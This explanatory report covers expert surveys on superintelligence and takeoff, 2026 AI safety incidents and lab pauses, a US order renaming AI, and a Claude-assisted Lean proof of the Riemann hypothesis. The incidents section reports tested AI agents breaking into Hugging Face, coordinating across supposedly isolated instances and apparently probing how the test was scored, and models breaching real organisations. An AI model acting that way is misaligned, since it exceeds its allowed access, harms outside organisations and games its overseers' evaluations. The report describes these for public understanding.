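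Most researchers did not picture AI as a ruler either. AI Impacts asked about eleven traits that some AI systems might have by 2043, and the only one the median respondent gave less than an even chance was taking actions to gain power.

### Sudden arrival

Researchers call the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". In many stories the machine god appears overnight, and Bostrom's fast takeoff scenario lasts minutes to days. The surveys cover only much longer periods. The table gives the median probability of each outcome, assuming human-level machines already exist.

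| Respondents | Outcome | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All groups, 2012–13 | Machines greatly surpass every human in most professions | 10% | 75% |
| Most-cited authors, 2012–13 | The same | 5% | 50% |
| Conference authors, 2016 | AI is vastly better than humans at all professions | 10% | 50% |
| Conference authors, 2023 | The same | 10% | 60% |
| Conference authors, 2023 | Technological progress becomes explosive | 20% | 80% |

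The median researcher thinks superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI within a generation, but probably not within two years. These opinions were very stable between 2016 and 2023, even though the expected date of human-level AI moved 14 years earlier. The median estimate of the chance that superintelligence would follow within two years stayed at 10%. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave the argument for an intelligence explosion an "about even chance" of being broadly correct.

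The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes a much faster takeoff, in which about nine months pass between an AI that outperforms the best human programmers and a superintelligence. That is still slower than in Fredric Brown's story, where the god appears instantly.

The main argument for a fast takeoff is that AI is already doing much of the work of AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's software as of November 2026, and that OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each workday of human labour. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that people should take seriously the idea that AI research could be fully automated within the next few years. This research is mostly digital and has clear measures of success, so it may be easier to automate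 than most other work. But the same paper notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can go at most ten times faster, however quickly machines do the rest. If people do a fiftieth, the limit is fifty times. Going from 90% automation to 98% therefore raises the limit from 10 to 50, while going from 50% to 58% raises it only from 2 to about 2.4. Progress could look modest for years and then speed up sharply as automation nears completion, unless computing power or the length of training runs became the new bottleneck.

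In the Cybernews poll, 26% of researchers said AI capable of improving itself with little human help already existed, and 21% expected it within two years. Only 6% thought superintelligence already existed, so most of those who said self-improving AI existed evidently don't believe it leads immediately to superintelligence. But the poll had 103 respondents, so each percentage point is about one person.

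### Dangerous without being a god

A superintelligence could have limits and still be dangerous to people. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the argument from chaos would apply to people too. They can't predict next month's weather, yet they have come to dominate every other large animal. A machine would only have to find more of the world's regularities than people have found, and nobody has shown that few are left. It could also control some things it couldn't predict. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright.

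Chess shows that a fairly small and quite fallible advantage can decide a contest. Deep Blue could not search to the end of most games, but it searched far enough ahead to beat Kasparov. In the earlier rating example, a machine that lost a quarter of the points won most of its matches.

The comparison is also weak because chess players start with the same pieces, whereas people start with all the factories, armies and power stations. A more intelligent system would have to obtain some of these, or persuade people to use them for it, before its intelligence gave it much of an advantage. Hinton thinks persuasion would be enough. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* quotes him as saying that AI could "cause complete chaos just by talking to people", and that it could also design dangerous computer viruses and biological ones. He gives a 10% chance that AI kills everyone, potentially within a decade.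 Somebody would still have to make the biological virus, and a system could design one without being all-knowing.

AI would need even less ability to cause a smaller disaster. In an assessment for the MIT AI Risk Initiative, described in the same article, more than 270 experts put a 10% chance on AI causing more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses in the next five years, unless there are more safeguards. AI could cause $100 billion in losses much more easily than a million deaths, so the financial threshold may account for most of the 10%.

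AI could also change societies without harming or overpowering anyone. The machines in Müller and Bostrom's survey question need only match a typical person at most professions, but governments would still have to decide how people should earn a living. The experts surveyed thought there was an even chance that such machines would exist by about the middle of the century.

In *The tyranny of the god scenario*, Wulfsohn (2018) describes how the image of a godlike AI can crowd out other possibilities. He had become convinced that a superintelligent machine would suddenly arrive with complete power over humanity and bring either salvation or extinction. If asked, he would have put the chance of this "god scenario" at well under 50%, but he thought about little else. Even videos of a dog barking at its reflection reminded him of how helpless people might one day be. He still considered the scenario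 a real possibility that deserved careful preparation. Once he could think about other scenarios, he worried most about the one he thought most likely, in which people keep control of AI and several world powers acquire it at about the same time.

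## 2026: safety incidents, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations since April, during tests that its staff or contractors had set up wrongly.

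These incidents gave the public a concrete reason to worry about controlling AI. They are poor evidence of how fast AI was improving, because nobody had put earlier models in the same situations.

In August OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic suspended its riskier training for several weeks. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for outside evaluators in the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed, and Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the whole industry didn't need to slow down. After another incident in September, OpenAI announced a wider pause and then dropped the planned release of the model GPT-6.1 Astra.

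The laboratories had ignored the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, so their pauses in 2026 were a real change. But Anthropic committed only to the outside evaluators, which it could arrange on its own. The pauses also hardly affected the supply of new models, and OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development, a federal system of regulation and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced the bills behind these demands (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). The bills would restrict any system whose training takes more than 10²⁵ operations until a safety review process exists, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. Epoch AI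 estimates that training GPT-4 in 2022 took about twice that many operations, so the pause would cover far more than superintelligence. Neither bill has left committee.

Voters also passed about 33 local measures restricting data centres. Landes warns against counting these as votes to slow AI, because most of the campaigns were about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

### The government renames AI

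President Trump had said that the United States was not going to put the brakes on AI. On 29 September he signed an executive order directing federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* reports that he disliked the word "artificial", which he compared to the "fake" in fake news. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, which prints the order in full, says the change was also meant to improve the technology's reputation and mentions a backlash over electricity prices and jobs.

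Under the order, "Super Intelligence" has the existing legal definition of AI unless the law changes. That definition covers machines that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, so it includes Deep Blue and programs that suggest films as well as very capable systems. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a definition that reflects greater ability, but only Congress can put one into law.

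Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's guide, concludes that the order changes very little for most companies, because it imposes no duties on them and has no penalties. But on 8 October Trump posted that the White House considers people who say "Artificial Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY". In late November he announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the American stock market, would soon make the new term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) points out that a binding rule would need a cost-benefit analysis and could face a free-speech challenge.

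The new name spread quickly around the government. Technology companies signed a separate "SI" accord on the day of the order, according to Compton (2026) in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that five days later Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Schwartz (2026) notes in *‘Artificial’ or ‘super’?* that not everyone thought the industry needed a new name.

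Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect far beyond the best human minds, which most of them think nobody has built, but the American government now uses it to mean AI, a technology that people have used for decades. In November, Musk credited "super intelligence" with a famous mathematical proof, in a post quoted by ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). A year earlier, this would have been a claim that superintelligence existed. But Musk had taken up the government's term at a White House event, so he may have meant only that AI produced the proof.

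The change also makes perceptions harder to study. Newspapers will mention "super intelligence" more often even if nobody thinks more about machines that surpass people, and someone who answers a poll about it may be thinking of a chatbot.

### From unit distances to the Riemann hypothesis

Musk was praising the last in a series of mathematical results that had begun six months earlier. On 20 May, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points, out of a given number on a flat surface, can be exactly one unit apart. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, this was the first fairly famous problem that a language model had resolved.

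In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had made progress on a question about prime numbers. Someone had asked the model to tackle the Riemann hypothesis. It failed, but Anthropic described the result as an "unintended byproduct" of the attempt. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

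The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to another, on whether the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted hours earlier about progress he had made on the same problem with Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. In October OpenAI published hundreds of results at once. Understanding AI reported 706 and Quanta Magazine 377, perhaps because they used different standards for counting results. According to Quanta, most of them came from a single prompt.

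On 20 November Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the primes thin out among larger numbers. There are 25 primes up to 100 and 78,498 up to a million. A standard formula estimates the second figure as about 78,628, which is 130 too many. Riemann connected such errors to a function that begins as a sum,

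ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

and that mathematicians extend to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The size of the errors depends on where this function equals zero. It does so at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis states that every other zero has a real part of exactly one half.

If the hypothesis is true, the error in the estimated number of primes up to *x* grows only slightly faster than the square root of *x*, so making *x* a hundred times larger makes the possible error a little over ten times larger. A single zero with a real part of 0.9 would make it grow about 63-fold instead. For primes up to a million, the hypothesis limits the error to about 550.

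Most mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and many had proved theorems that assume it. Alpöge's proof makes those theorems unconditional. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions, on which many further results depend.

### What the computers checked

Alpöge published about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. Lean is a language in which people or AI models can write mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes it as a way to reduce the repeated manual checking that mathematicians do to find small errors.

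Every proof in Lean must start from a few axioms and proceed by fixed rules. For example, someone who has proved A and that A implies B can conclude B. A small program called the kernel checks each step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the kernel's literal, rule-bound method with the statistical methods of AI models like Claude. Style doesn't affect the kernel's results, unlike the ratings people gave ChatGPT's answers.

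Eight days before the announcement, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof that an AI produces. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) matches these questions to the checks people made. The table adds details from *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a number theorist's record of his own tests.

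| Question | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match what mathematicians mean? | It matches the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics |
| Does the code compile? | All 175,187 files compile |
| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | Yes, using only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? | Lean's kernel and several independently written ones accept it |

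On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were both correct. They expressed "full confidence" in the proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers they used are mathematically proven not to accept invalid arguments. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

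Rubinstein used Anthropic's own Claude Code to run his tests, but the kernels, rather than Claude, determined whether the proof passed. He published his scripts so that anyone can repeat the tests, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT did his own checks. The proof could be wrong only if every one of the independently written checkers had a bug that let the same mistake through. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but it is only a few lines long and was in Mathlib before Alpöge began.

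A successful check applies only to what is in the code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, whose paper Torres summarises, found that OpenAI's Lean proof of its Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to its written proof, so checking either proof gives little evidence about the other. Alpöge avoided this problem because he did not produce a written proof.

Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in the announcement, which came in the same week as its stock market launch. Such an interest is a reason for caution about most AI companies' claims, because outsiders depend on the company's account of its tests. It matters little for the correctness of this proof, since anyone with enough computing power can check the files without using Claude. It matters more for claims about how Claude found the proof, because Alpöge used an internal version of the model that outsiders can't test.

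### What nobody understands yet

Alpöge admits that he published the proof before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it. In a press report reproduced by Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Brian Conrad, a Stanford number theorist, called releasing a proof without fully understanding it "frankly completely outrageous". James Maynard, an Oxford number theorist and Fields medalist, was "super excited" by the solution but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI.

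Mathematicians know the proof's general approach. In the twentieth century they proved a version of the hypothesis for some simpler number systems, and the new proof extends methods from that work to the ordinary whole numbers. The details are much less clear. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide that derives the hypothesis from one central inequality, but it reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements and proves none of them outright. The gaps in the guide cast no doubt on the Lean proof.

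On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, posted a shorter version of the proof. It has about 76,000 lines of code, less than a two-hundredth of the original length, and passed the same kinds of checks the next day. A shorter proof is easier to study, but Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA and one of the best known in the world, ranks proofs by how well people have "digested" them, and he placed this one among the least digested. How well people understand the proof affects its value. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile said that a correct proof that people understood would be "something like a Rosetta Stone" connecting different branches of mathematics, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann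 Hypothesis*. So far mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but understand only some of those connections.

The prize is also undecided. The Clay Institute's rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so it cannot be awarded before December 2028. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era". IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December that no journal had yet published a complete human-readable account.

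Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had been working on the problem for almost twelve years without AI. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Masullo's 940-page draft proof, a year earlier than planned. Within about eight hours, readers had used AI models to find problems in it. Masullo said it was not fit for submission. Conrad, who had been reading the draft for months, considered it credible and without major gaps, but he is not a neutral judge because he supervised Masullo's doctorate.

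Masullo's draft uses a completely different approach from Alpöge's, so it could still be valuable even though it would no longer be first. Masullo can explain the argument, but nobody has shown that it works.

The proof is hard to treat as a measure of Claude's ability alone, because Alpöge chose the general approach and guided the model through weeks of work, though Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". The proof shows what an expert can do with an advanced model, which may be much more than the model could do from a single request.

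### How surprising was the proof?

Almost nobody had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Superforecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Tao speculated in mid-October that an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis might come in 2050. Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* shows that the Metaculus forecast was in the 2040s in July and about 2035 just before the announcement. Claude itself, when asked, put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05%.

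Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single such event doesn't make the forecast wrong. The other forecasts are more worrying because they all erred in the same direction. Researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem of this kind, and it took about three.

Forecasters outside the laboratory also couldn't take account of work it hadn't disclosed. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement begins on 6 October, so the work was under way when Tao made his guess ten days later.

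A few people made more accurate predictions. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt, at even odds, that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026. Schwartz won $200 about six weeks before the deadline.

In response to the proof, traders on one prediction market raised the probability that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 from 5% to over 50% in about a week. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solution it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thinks 5% was too low but the rise was an overreaction. Although a proof about prime numbers is evidence of what AI can do in mathematics, it gives no direct evidence of how hard P versus NP is.

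Mathematicians had seen AI solve increasingly difficult problems since May. People who don't follow mathematics probably heard mainly about the last and most famous one, and so saw one sudden advance instead of a rapid series of them.

### Does skill in mathematics generalise?

Eliezer Yudkowsky was much more alarmed than surprised. He wrote that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He argued that the famous problems AI had solved earlier might have happened to be easy for it, but that nobody could say this about the Riemann hypothesis.

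He is right that a test named beforehand is better evidence than one chosen afterwards. But people seem to have chosen the Riemann hypothesis mainly because it was famous and hard. In Bostrom's thought experiment, for example, it is only the AI's goal, and almost any difficult problem would have worked. Hofstadter and others also named chess as a test in advance, and Deep Blue passed it without general intelligence.

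Tao gave a better reason in March, when he said mathematicians valued the problem because a solution would probably need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. People will have to understand the proof to learn whether Alpöge and Claude found either.

Yudkowsky also compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to 90%, but most of the work of reaching that level is done by 15%. The comparison assumes that skill in mathematics and danger to humanity lie on a single scale, as grades of uranium do, which his critics doubt. Understanding AI suggests that AI models may solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

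Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, went further than Yudkowsky in one respect by announcing, in an essay on X on 22 November, that "superintelligence is arriving". *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he called the atomic bomb "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. Wang must have meant the word in the researchers' sense, because superintelligence in the government's sense had arrived long before.

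He argued that the hypothesis may be the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever posed, so a lack of intelligence no longer holds AI back. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as saying that AI still needs "domain-specific know-how, plumbing and experimentation" to surpass people everywhere. He also argued that AI research demands less intellect than the hypothesis did, so AI will soon be able to automate that research and improve itself.

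As support, Wang pointed to December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 began solving the hardest questions in an American mathematics competition for school students. In *Superintelligence is arriving*, Raj (2026) describes the next two years, when models became much better at coding, cybersecurity and working through long tasks on their own. This is good evidence that gains in mathematics can come before gains elsewhere. But a computer can check the results of most coding and hacking tasks, much as it can check a proof, so the precedent doesn't show that the gains will extend to every field.

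Yudkowsky's claim is narrower than Wang's. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Many sceptics could agree with that but would disagree about how much of the work that matters can be tested this way, especially in AI research. A researcher can quickly measure whether a new program runs faster, but it takes much longer to find out whether a new direction of research was worth pursuing. As recently as November, METR's staff found none of the models' designs for a new evaluation useful.

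Wang's essay also understates what he concedes, because the slow experiments that Amodei described could hold back even a very intelligent system.

Wang called it "lazy" thinking to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that companies need only make it safe, and he opposed any "handover" of society to AI. He wrote that Zuckerberg had asked every laboratory to use most of its computing power to serve people instead of making AI improve itself. This rule would suit Meta, which is behind its competitors Anthropic and OpenAI in research and has billions of users to serve. But it would also slow AI self-improvement, which Wang fears most, so Meta's commercial motive is not a reason to reject it.

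### Polls on the pace of AI

Most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast before the events of the summer and autumn. The table lists four national polls from 2026 by date.

| Poll | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | February | 63% said AI was advancing too fast |
| Quinnipiac University | March | 51% said its pace was faster than they had expected |
| YouGov | Late May to early June | 71% said AI was advancing too fast |
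| AP-NORC | Late September | 64% said AI was developing too quickly |

These results don't establish a rise in the spring followed by a fall, because the polls used different methods. Pew and AP-NORC invite people at random to join their panels, while YouGov uses volunteers and adjusts the results to match the population. The pollsters also worded their questions differently. Any of these differences could explain a gap of seven or eight points. Pew and AP-NORC, whose methods are the most alike, found almost the same result seven months apart.

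Of the four polls, only AP-NORC's followed the break-ins at Hugging Face and the laboratories' first pauses. It shows no sign that these events made the public more worried about the pace of AI progress. The polls can't rule out an increase, though, because nobody asked the same question of similar samples just before and after the events, and Pew last asked its yearly question about concern in June.

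Most Republicans also thought AI was moving too fast in the same month that the president, a Republican, ruled out slowing it down. They were less likely to say so than the public as a whole, by five points in YouGov's poll and ten points in AP-NORC's.

Differences by age are less consistent. Younger people objected more when AP-NORC asked about AI's development, while older people objected more when Fox News asked about its use. A young person looking for a first job and a pensioner dealing with an automated helpline may both want AI to slow down, but for different reasons, so their answers may depend on whether the question is about "development" or "use".

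Quinnipiac's question measures surprise, and the other three measure disapproval. A mathematician astonished and delighted by the proof could say "faster than expected" without saying "too fast".

No poll on the pace of AI published by early December seems to have been conducted after the proof, so it is unknown whether the public found it surprising, alarming or even interesting. If Pew repeats its February question in 2027, the results will allow the first direct comparison of opinion before and after the proof, though they will also reflect the summer's break-ins, the elections and other events.
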